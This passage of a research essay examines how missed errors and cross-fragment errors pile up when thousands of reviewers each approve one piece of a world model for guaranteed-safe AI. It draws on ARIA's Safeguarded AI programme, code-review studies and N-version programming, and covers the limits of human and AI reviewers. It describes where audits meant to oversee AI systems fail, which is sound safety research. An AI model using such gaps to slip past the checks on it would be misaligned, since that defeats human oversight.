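# How errors add up when thousands of reviewers each approve one fragment of a large artifact

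## Auditing a world model one piece at a time

Some technical texts, such as a large company's source code or an encyclopedia, are too long for any one person to read. People check such a text by dividing it among reviewers, who each read one fragment and record an approval, or sign-off. Once every fragment has its sign-off, the organisation treats the whole artifact as checked.

A world model can still contain errors after reviewers have approved every fragment. Reviewers miss some errors inside their own fragments, and across thousands of fragments even a low miss rate leaves many errors. Other errors come from the way fragments fit together, so a perfectly careful reviewer who reads only one fragment will miss them.

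The problem matters for AI safety plans that need people to audit a world model, an explicit mathematical model of the part of the world in which an AI system will act. The model is paired with a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. Given both, a computer can look for a proof that the system will meet the specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

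Such a proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a formula. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n time steps, and a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) provably meets the specification inside the model. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%, even if the proof has no errors.

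A short program can check the proof, a few hundred lines long by Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate, but people must still read the model and the specification. They rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 3 consists of causal models "fully audited by human domain experts". Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. At Level 5, an AI writes the specification as a composition of parts and humans audit every part, but the definition does not require them to audit the parts in combination.

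### The code review analogy

David Dalrymple, first author of the paper above, described an earlier version of the plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post that was online by December 2022 under the name davidad. One of its central hypotheses is that developers could train a world model accurate enough to plan against yet "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the way people understand existing science. Nobody understands all of science, so the hypothesis is about a group whose members each know a part.

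The post describes a process in which AI services called modellers would write most of the formal description, leaving humans to do "something more like code review" and comment in ordinary language. A version-control system, which programmers use to record changes to a shared text, would track edits to the pieces of the model and each human stakeholder's review status for each piece. It would also record where people defer to one another and where they have agreed to disagree.

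One objection in the questions and answers below the post is that humans are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. The objection is about specifications, but it applies equally to a world model. In reply, davidad gives three reasons for hope. First, the best formal descriptions may be surprisingly compact. Second, AI assistants may help, though he warns that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. Third, he calls Google's codebase highly reliable even though it has several billion lines. By his count, at least three humans have reviewed each line.

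The analogy is incomplete, however many people review each line. People have reviewed every line of Google's codebase, but that is only one possible reason the codebase as a whole is reliable. Google's engineers also run the code, test it and repair it when it fails in use. A world model used to certify an AI system before deployment gets far less of that kind of correction.

### How the plan became a government programme, and how it changed

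In March 2024 davidad added a note to the post calling it largely outdated and pointing readers to Safeguarded AI, his new £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper": AI components that model the setting in which another AI will operate, prove bounds on what that AI can do there, and let it act only within them. Dalrymple writes that the models "must be audited by teams of humans" because the world model is the root of trust for the whole arrangement. Humans must therefore be able to read the modelling language.

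The model could become very large. The most ambitious goal in ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (April 2024) is a single coherent composite of models of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Research teams would have to find ways to join quite different kinds of models. Some would run side by side and have to agree at specified interfaces. In other cases, the behaviour of one system would set the parameters of another. The call also describes mathematical modelling as split into clusters whose members do not know each other's abstractions, and treats this as part of the problem to solve. Auditors would be split in the same way, since an expert in one cluster is poorly placed to notice what an expert in another takes for granted.

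ARIA has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the programme had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper and broadened the modelling tools into a general toolkit for "mathematical assurance and auditability". Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.

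*Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (Ammann, thesis of May 2026), gives a second reason. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tooling and made cybersecurity the first field of application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems such as power grids and is now putting £22 million into eight projects on provably secure software and hardware. Scientific models, including those of epidemics and the climate, remain a later ambition.

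The human role has changed too. Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to produce formal work and software to check the proofs. As agents do more of this work, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and audit carefully. If the tools work, "a small human team" could audit the work of a much larger number of agents.

This improves on having people read everything, because a proof checker does not make mistakes from fatigue and humans have less text to review, though it is hard to guess how much less. A specification for a power grid or an operating system may still be more than one person can hold in mind, in which case the team will divide it. Humans also still have to review the assumptions, which is where fragments tend to conflict.

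### An epidemic, a power grid and three kinds of error

Dalrymple's first thesis uses a lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand on the power grid, as an example of why models from different fields have to work together. A toy version of this example is enough to define the terms.

Suppose a world model has two fragments. The epidemic fragment predicts who falls ill and who stays at home, and uses this to predict how much electricity the city uses. Each day it outputs one number, labelled "daily demand, megawatts". The grid fragment uses this number to predict whether the power stays on. The city's power stations can supply 1,200 megawatts. Under lockdown the city draws 1,000 megawatts on average and 1,400 at the evening peak. The specification is that a lockdown must not cause a blackout.

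The epidemiologists who wrote the first fragment used "daily demand" to mean the average, so their fragment outputs 1,000. The engineers who wrote the second took it to mean the peak, since the peak determines whether a grid fails. The second fragment therefore compares 1,000 with 1,200 and predicts no blackout, but the real city would have one every evening.

The fragments then go out for review. An epidemiologist checks the first against the utility's records, finds that mean demand is 1,000 megawatts, and approves it. A power engineer confirms that the grid fails when peak demand exceeds supply, and approves that fragment too. Both are right about what they read. Software that compares units finds no mismatch, since both fragments use megawatts. A proof checker will accept a proof that the lockdown is safe, because the lockdown is safe in the combined model.

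This is an **interface error**, in which two fragments are based on different assumptions about what passes between them. A suspicious reader might question the vague label, but would have to open the other fragment to learn that anything was wrong.

In a variation of the example, somebody drops a zero while copying from the utility's records, so the epidemic fragment outputs 100. This is a **local error**, one that a competent reader could find from the fragment and its sources alone. A reviewer may still miss it. The **detection rate** is the probability that a reviewer finds an error that is present in the fragment. More time raises this rate, and a second reader may too. Neither helps reviewers catch the confusion of mean and peak if they each look at only one fragment.

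An **interaction error** is harder to picture. Here every fragment is correct as written and the interfaces agree, yet the combined behaviour is wrong. Suppose the two teams have settled on peak demand, and the model now also covers the effect of power cuts on people. Each daily hour of cuts sends some residents to relatives outside the city and lowers the peak by 100 megawatts. With P for the peak and H for the hours of cuts, the epidemic fragment computes

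P = 1,400 − 100H.

The grid operator needs one hour of cuts for every 100 megawatts by which the peak exceeds supply, so when it does the grid fragment computes

H = (P − 1,200) / 100.

Suppose both equations are true of the city. People there react within hours, so the city settles where both equations hold at once, with a peak of 1,300 megawatts and one hour of cuts every day. But in the combined model, the epidemic fragment receives each day's figure for cuts at midnight and applies it to the following day. On the first day there have been no cuts, so the peak is 1,400 and the operator imposes two hours. On the second day those two hours bring the peak down to 1,200, and the cuts stop. On the third day the peak is back at 1,400, and the model goes on alternating between two hours of cuts and none.

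Suppose the specification is that hospitals must never lose power two days in a row, because their batteries need a day without an outage to recharge. The model meets this specification, but the real city violates it every day. Each reviewer has checked a true equation, and the two teams agree on every quantity and when to exchange it. The fault appears only when someone runs the two fragments together or works through both equations using the timetable.

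Interface and interaction errors are together called **cross-fragment errors**. The border between the two is not perfectly sharp (one could call the midnight timetable an assumption that nobody examined), but the remedies differ. If each team writes a contract stating what its fragment assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return, comparing the two contracts exposes the confusion of mean and peak but may not reveal the alternating power cuts.

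These examples cast doubt on davidad's expectation, in the Open Agency post, that if any of the plan's main hypotheses were false, this would show before deployment and the attempt would flop rather than end in catastrophe. That may hold for a model that is visibly too hard to build or understand. But a cross-fragment error gives no such warning, because the version-control system shows a sign-off on every piece, just as it would if the model were sound.

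### Why the evidence has to come from other fields

Nobody is known to have measured how often this happens when people audit a formal world model, and a brief search of preprints posted since June 2025 turned up no direct study. The closest work found was *VeriPhy* (2026), which proposes an AI system that evaluates and refines world models by reasoning about physics. In the last phase of its roadmap, human reviewers would audit the system's reasoning and veto or edit changes to its stored state. The planned experiment would inject bad changes and count how many the reviewers catch that an automatic filter would have missed. It would also record how long each review takes and how often reviewers agree. The roadmap lists fatigue and rubber-stamping as risks and proposes showing reviewers only the borderline cases. Even a good result would apply only to single changes in one system and would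 not show how thousands of approved pieces behave together.

In February 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £14.2 million for version control and user interfaces, including tools to help domain experts audit and edit models. Although ARIA could have produced its own figures, it chose to judge the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme, covering relevance, usefulness and performance. Those reviews could be favourable even if users missed errors while auditing with the tools.

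Detection rates are also hard to measure, because one has to know which errors were there to find. An experimenter can easily plant a dropped zero in one fragment, but planting an error that spans two fragments takes more work because each half has to look right to a specialist. The alternative is to wait for the artifact to fail in use and trace the failures back, but no world model of the size ARIA described in 2024 has been in use.

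The evidence has to come from people who already approve large artifacts in pieces and sometimes learn afterwards what they missed: programmers, Wikipedia editors, people who write formal specifications, scientists who couple simulation models, and engineers who certify aircraft. None of these cases matches a world model exactly, and some of the differences bias the evidence in a known direction. Programs run every day and their users report faults, so counts of missed errors in software include many that the auditors of a world model would never hear about. Much of the research on review also measured people reading what other people wrote. Ammann worries that AI systems now produce work faster than auditing methods built around human authors can handle, and the older figures don't show whether reviewers do better or worse on machine-written text.

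## What one reviewer catches in one fragment

Davidad's analogy rests on Google's codebase, so Google is a good place to see what a sign-off involves. Engineers there approve one change at a time rather than the whole codebase, and in the mid-2010s they added about 20,000 changes on an average workday. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016, interviews with 12 Google employees, and a survey of 44.

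### One change on its way to approval

Suppose an engineer wants to change how a billing program rounds prices. She edits a few lines in her own copy of the code and uploads the edit to Critique, Google's review tool. Critique runs automatic checks and shows a diff, which compares the new lines with the ones they replace. It also suggests reviewers, favouring people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files. A reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and waits for the engineer to reply or upload a new version. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change LGTM, for "looks good to me", and the engineer can add it to the codebase.

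These fragments are small. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change modifies 24 lines, and over a third of changes touch only one file. More than 80% go through at most one round of corrections, and the median review is over in less than four hours. Developers review a median of four changes a week and spend a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. That suggests about forty minutes per change, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate.

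In a book chapter on its review process, Google says an LGTM ("looks good to me") means that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers can understand it. Google considers the second more important. It asks reviewers to accept the author's approach unless it is deficient, and to approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect. These rules are sensible for software that people will keep testing and repairing. But an auditor of a world model who followed them would approve a fragment because it was better than the previous version, and that standard is too low if a safety proof depends on the fragment being correct.

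The approvals also show little about how closely anyone read the changes. Most changes at Google receive no comment beyond the approval, so a reviewer who studied all 24 lines and found no problems leaves the same record as one who glanced at them. Many engineers comment and approve in the same step, trusting the author to make the corrections, so the author may be the only person who has read the final version.

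### Three approvals, often from one person

Sadowski and colleagues found in Google's logs that the median code change had one reviewer, and fewer than 25% of changes had more than one. Even very large changes averaged fewer than two. These figures exclude changes with no reviewer, so they don't understate the number of reviewers per change. The logs therefore don't support Davidad's claim that at least three humans had reviewed each line of Google's code.

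The figure of three may come from Google's rules, which require three kinds of approval. Google describes them as follows:

- Another engineer, often a teammate, confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible. This is the LGTM.
- An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there.
- Someone with "readability", a qualification that Google grants for each programming language, confirms that the code follows the language's style and best practices.

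One person can give all three approvals, and in most reviews one person does. An author who owns the directory and has readability supplies the second and third automatically and needs only an LGTM from one other engineer. A change can therefore meet every requirement when only its author and one other engineer have read it. Google deliberately keeps the number of reviewers low because, in its experience, additional reviewers add too little to justify the extra work.

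The logs record reviewers per change, while davidad was counting reviewers per line, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A line that engineers have rewritten several times has been through several reviews, but the reviewer of a later edit sees unchanged lines only as background, if at all, and isn't asked to approve them. Practice may also have changed between 2016 and his post in 2022.

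### What reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird then classified 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen review discussions. Of these comments, 78 (14%) concerned defects, including 65 about slips in logic, such as a wrong condition, and six about high-level problems. Suggestions for cleaner or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects. One senior developer reported seeing reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same change.

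Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, counted defects instead of comments, where a defect was anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. Their data came from nine review meetings that Mäntylä attended at a company that makes engineering design software, and from 23 reviews by student groups. Of the 388 defects found at the company and 371 found by the students, about 75% had no effect on what the program did. These defects made the code hard to understand or modify, such as a misleading name or a duplicated function. Errors that could make the program fail were about 20% of the defects at the company and 13% among the students, partly because the programmers had already tested their code and removed some of these errors before the review.

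Both sets of percentages describe what reviewers reported, not what share of errors they caught, because nobody knew how many errors the code contained. If reviewers write few comments about defects, they may be missing many, or there may be few to find. The figures do show that a review with plenty of comments and corrections can be mostly about clarity. Clarity matters in a world model too, since auditors have to understand it, but a large number of comments would be weak evidence that anyone had tested the fragment against the facts.

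Reviewers sometimes look beyond the fragment. Some of the functional defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded at the company were wrong or missing calls to other parts of the software, and a few were in code that was not under review. Most of these reviewers were on the author's team and worked on the same area of the code, so they already knew much of the code around the change.

That knowledge appears to account for most of a reviewer's ability to find errors. Bacchelli and Bird asked programmers how much understanding each purpose of review requires, and finding defects ranked highest. Some 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. For a small change to unfamiliar code, one respondent wrote, "it is often necessary to read through much more code than that being reviewed". And 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which is usually deeper and more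 likely to identify subtle defects. Splitting a world model by discipline gives each auditor a fragment in a familiar subject, which should help with finding errors inside that fragment, but the auditor will be unfamiliar with the neighboring fragments.

### What gets past them

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) traced bug fixes at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, back to earlier changes that reviewers had approved. Every change there needs approval from at least one reviewer, and changes that affect how modules interact also need a "super review" from one of about 30 designated people. The researchers matched 28,127 reviews to changes that entered the main codebase in 2013 and concluded that 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced bugs.

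The number depends on a method called SZZ. For each commit (a recorded change) that fixes a bug, SZZ finds the lines that the fix removed or rewrote. It then finds the earlier change that last touched those lines and labels it as the cause of the bug, if that change predates the bug report.

This method can blame a change that had nothing wrong with it. When Kononenko and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 39 of 429 blamed changes had only had their comments, blank lines or formatting altered. Mozilla also gives bug numbers to ordinary tasks. The largest commit in the data, an imported outside library of about 1.1 million lines, had one. The researchers discarded that commit for its size, but smaller pieces of new work probably remained among the "fixes". A rewritten line may also have been correct when the reviewer approved it, and become wrong only after somebody changed another file.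 SZZ does not distinguish this kind of cross-fragment error from an ordinary oversight.

Other features of the method lower the figure. SZZ ignores lines that a fix adds, so if a programmer repairs an error only by inserting a missing check, SZZ doesn't link the error to any earlier change. It also misses every bug that nobody has yet reported. The 54% is therefore rough, and more likely too high than too low. But even if SZZ wrongly flagged half of those changes, more than a quarter of approved changes at an organisation with a strict review policy would still have introduced a bug.

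In a 2014 study of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK, McIntosh and colleagues found that software components had more defects after release when reviewers had covered fewer of the changes or discussed them less. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with the original Qt data and new data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review depended on which other variables were in the statistical model, and models without review fitted the data as well or better. A component's size and earlier defects were more reliable predictors of later defects.

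This result means that nobody can judge a component's quality from the share of it that reviewers have approved, which is the figure that a version-control system for a world model would most naturally display. Review may still have an effect, because troublesome components may attract a different kind of review, and that is hard to separate from the effect of review itself with statistics of this sort.

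### Planted errors, whole and split

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase and colleagues gave 28 people a change to a small Java game with three functional errors planted in it. The participants were professional developers, doctoral students and master's students, and each had first practised by adding three features to the game. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files. It combined two separate jobs, adding a new behaviour for one enemy and reorganising code that all the enemies share.

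Half of the participants received everything as a single change, and the other half received the two jobs as two changes. Each group had 14 people, and each person had three errors to find, so 42 detections were possible per group. The single-change group made 20 (about 48%) and the two-change group made 17 (about 40%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The overall detection rate was about 44%. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an older estimate, by Boehm and Basili, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects.

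The average was 44%, but only one of the 28 participants found the third error. Some errors are much harder to see than others, and a reviewer's average is a poor guide to how often they catch the hard ones. The participants were also new to the code and spent a median of about 13 minutes on the whole review. An expert with a week to spend on one fragment of a world model should do better, but how much better is unknown.

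Splitting the change reduced false alarms. Readers of the single change reported six errors that were not there, while readers of the split version reported one (p = 0.03). Readers of the split version also suggested more improvements, 19 against 7, although that could be chance. The researchers judged from the screen recordings that people with the single change looked less at the surrounding code. The groups took about the same time and understood the purpose of the change about equally well.

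So smaller pieces seem to make a reviewer more precise but no more likely to find what is wrong. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. However, di Biase and colleagues cite work by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

The researchers split the text at a sensible point, between two unrelated jobs, but everyone in the second group reviewed both halves. When thousands of people share the audit of a world model, the person who reviews one half of such a text usually never reads the other. The experiment does not show how that separation affects the review.

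Paul and colleagues (2021) studied code reviews in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so these counts don't give a detection rate. Defects were more likely to escape when a change spanned more directories and when its files had a longer history of edits. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when they spent longer on the review and when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work.

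Given the finding about directories, splitting a change so that each reviewer has only one directory would probably help with defects inside a directory, but no reviewer would then be checking that the directories agree. That check matters because a change that spans several directories often does so because code in one relies on code in another. Google has met a milder version of this problem. In its chapter on review, it concedes that a series of small changes can be easier to digest one by one but harder to understand as part of a larger scheme. For major new projects, it requires a separate design review before any code review begins.

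### Review since AI began writing the code

In all of these studies, people reviewed what other people had written, at a pace that people set, but that pace has changed. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that are added to the codebase when merged). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

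Output per developer doubled. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The company coped partly by doing more human review, but mostly by shifting review to automated tools. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

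Quality did not visibly suffer. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures cover only the short term and miss defects and outages that nobody traces to a particular change. The automated reviewers may have made up for the thinner human review. Human review may also have been catching few serious errors already, which would fit the Microsoft figures.

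It is still unclear whether reviewers are better or worse at finding errors in machine-written code than in human-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to hesitate more over these changes, but nobody planted errors to test whether they catch more as a result.

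Reviewers themselves report that the work has become harder. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed survey responses from 2,590. They asked how things had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI:

| Experience of reviewers | More often than before | Less often than before |
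|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

These are impressions, and only about 9% of the people invited took part, but smaller studies had similar results. Respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests to review, including low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners, several of whom described code that looked right locally but fit badly with the rest of the system. One could no longer change parts of his own system because he could not trace why they were there.

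In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said that using AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. But people who used AI found it no easier to keep up with the volume than people who didn't. The researchers suspect that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helps reviewers keep up.

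In the same survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, since automated tools now deal with many small slips. This shift could in principle help reviewers catch cross-fragment errors, but they need to know the rest of the system to judge how a change fits into it. Some interviewees said that the code now changes too fast for them to keep track of what depends on what. Another recalled an AI-written fix to an email product that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone into the codebase.

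## How missed errors add up across thousands of fragments

The experiments on review measure what one person finds in one fragment. A large audit consists of thousands of such reviews, and a short formula gives the number of errors left. The inputs below are illustrative.

Let N be the number of fragments, d the average number of local errors in each fragment before review, p the detection rate, and r the number of people who review each fragment. The artifact starts with N·d local errors. Each reviewer misses a given error with probability 1 − p. If reviewers miss errors independently of one another, the error gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)ʳ, so the expected number left is

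N · d · (1 − p)ʳ.

Suppose an artifact has 10,000 fragments containing 5,000 errors, and that p is 0.6, the older estimate for software review that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite. One reviewer per fragment leaves 2,000 errors, two leave 800, and four leave 128. Getting the expected number below one takes ten reviewers per fragment, or 100,000 readings. If p is instead 0.44, as di Biase and colleagues measured, one reviewer per fragment leaves 2,800 errors and four leave about 490.

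Most of the sign-offs are still correct. After one review, the 2,000 remaining errors lie in at most 2,000 of the 10,000 fragments, so at least 80% of the sign-offs are for fragments with no local error. An organisation that spot-checked a few approved fragments could easily find nothing wrong.

The formula also assumes that reviewers have the same chance of catching every error. Suppose instead that 20% of the errors are ones that no reviewer would notice, perhaps because a wrong equation looks right to everyone trained in the field. Those 1,000 errors would remain no matter how many reviewers the organisation added.

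### Counting the places between fragments

Cross-fragment errors add to these. A set of 10,000 fragments contains about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Checking every pair at forty minutes each, roughly Google's pace for a small code change, would take about 17,000 person-years.

Most pairs of fragments don't interact, though. If each fragment exchanges information with six others, there are 10,000 × 6 / 2 = 30,000 interfaces, and checking them at the same pace would take about ten person-years. A large programme can staff that work, provided that somebody has a complete list of the interfaces and assigns people to them.

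If nobody checks the interfaces between fragments and 1% of them are faulty, fragment reviewers will miss 300 errors. That is a modest addition to the 2,000 local errors left after one round of review. But after four rounds only 128 local errors remain, less than half the number of interface errors, so further rounds of fragment review would be a poor use of reviewers' time.

Dividing the artifact into smaller fragments makes this worse. If the organisation splits the same text into 20,000 fragments, the number of local errors stays at 5,000. But if each fragment still touches six others, there are 60,000 interfaces, and at the same fault rate 600 of them are faulty. Smaller fragments may be easier to review, but they help only if reviewers catch enough extra errors to outweigh the added interface faults.

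The count of 30,000 doesn't cover interaction errors, which can involve three or more fragments. There are about 167 billion possible groups of three, so nobody can look for these errors by checking every group.

### Why independent reviewers miss the same errors

The most optimistic part of the formula is the exponent r, which treats each new reviewer as a fresh chance to catch every error. Software engineers have tested a similar assumption in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

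Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that teams can work independently and still fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. If one picks two versions at random and runs them on the same random input, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

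where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. If failures were independent, the probability would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so whenever some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, or 0.26, because the coins share the same condition even though neither affects the other.

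That gap is small, but it can grow quickly as versions are added. In one hypothetical case, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed spread of difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen.

The same reasoning applies to review, with errors in place of inputs and misses in place of failures. Review has an advantage because an error gets through only if every reviewer misses it, whereas a majority vote goes wrong when most versions fail. Adding reviewers therefore does catch more of the hard errors, though slowly. Every column of the table starts with the same 5,000 errors, of which a single reviewer catches 60% on average, and the columns differ only in how much the errors vary in difficulty.

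| Reviewers per fragment | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if reviewers catch half the errors 90% of the time and the other half 30% | Errors left if 20% are invisible and reviewers catch the rest 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 128 | 600 | 1,016 |
| 10 | about 0.5 | 71 | 1,000 |

With two reviewers, hard errors and invisible errors give the same total. An organisation that had only used two reviewers per fragment could not tell from its totals whether a third and fourth were worth paying for.

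### What happened when people tried it

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran every version on a million more.

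Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. An audit could have the same problem, because the errors that reach a second reviewer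 are the ones the first missed.

Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single application. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the two researchers note that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components. Their experiment therefore concerns local errors, and its participants wrote programs rather than reviewing them.

More direct evidence comes from N-fold inspection, in which several small teams inspect the same document separately and then pool what they find. Martin and Tsai proposed the method in *N-Fold Inspection* (1990) for requirements documents, which describe what a planned system has to do. To test it, they planted 99 faults in a 22-page document about railway traffic control and gave it to teams of three students. Schneider, Tsai and Martin ran a second experiment with nine teams in *An experimental study of fault detection in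 user requirements documents* (1992).

Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report the results of the repeat experiment in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*. One team found 35.1% of the planted faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%. If the teams had missed faults independently, nine with that detection rate should have found about 98%. Together they missed 22%, about eleven times the 2% that would be expected.

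In their own experiments, Kantorowitz and colleagues used a two-page document about a costume shop with 18 planted faults. In one experiment with seven teams, no fault was found by every team, most were found by fewer than half of the teams, and three were found by none. Doubling the time from 20 minutes to 40 made little difference, so the teams probably didn't miss faults just because they ran out of time.

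Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results. In the model, a team has a 90% chance of finding the most obvious fault, and the chance falls linearly to zero as faults get harder to find. No number of teams would find the remaining faults. Under the model, final-year students can find at most about 80% of all faults, and less experienced students about 60%. The 80% limit matches the illustrative 20% of invisible errors, but it is only rough. In the costume-shop experiments, seven teams of final-year students averaged 83.3%, slightly above it. An experiment with nine teams also can't show whether a tenth would have found something new.

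Experience raised the limit on how many errors reviewers caught in these student experiments, but it does not reliably prevent missed errors. When researchers hired 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application, none of them found all seven known holes, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so pooling many reviewers' findings would leave someone with many false alarms to sort through.

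### When the extra reviewers are language models

An organisation that can't afford four experts per fragment could run a language model many times on each fragment. This helps only if the runs miss different errors.

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this on a very small scale. Four AI reviewers each examined five short functions five times. Each function contained a planted error that broke a convention of a specialised field, such as aviation or medical coding. The reviewers caught the error in 57 of the 100 runs, close to the 60% in the example above.

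The successes were very unevenly spread. In 11 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and function, the reviewer caught the error in all five runs, and in eight it never did. If the runs had been independent, five misses in a row would have happened about 1.5% of the time. Running the same model again therefore caught almost no additional errors.

Switching models sometimes helped. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude labeled the swapped values correct in all five runs, while Gemini caught the error every time. But all four reviewers missed a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes in every run. The panel was less varied than its size suggests, because two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models.

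The detection rates mean little on their own, because Zietsman chose obscure errors and newer models may know these conventions. The pattern matters more, and it fits other work that Zietsman summarises. In one 2025 study, errors in tests written by language models clustered more tightly than human errors. In another, by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, voting among models tended to select wrong answers that the models shared, but a method that favoured diverse answers recovered up to 95% of the gain that full independence would have given.

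*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can write software and prove it correct, provides a larger example. Each of four agent configurations attempted 2,705 specifications twice, once writing the code itself and once with the code supplied. All eight attempts failed on 219 specifications. If the failures had been independent, multiplying the eight failure rates would predict fewer than one such specification. A failed proof is not the same as a missed error, but this result shows that AI systems' failures can be far from independent even when the systems come from different companies.

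### Estimating the errors that nobody found

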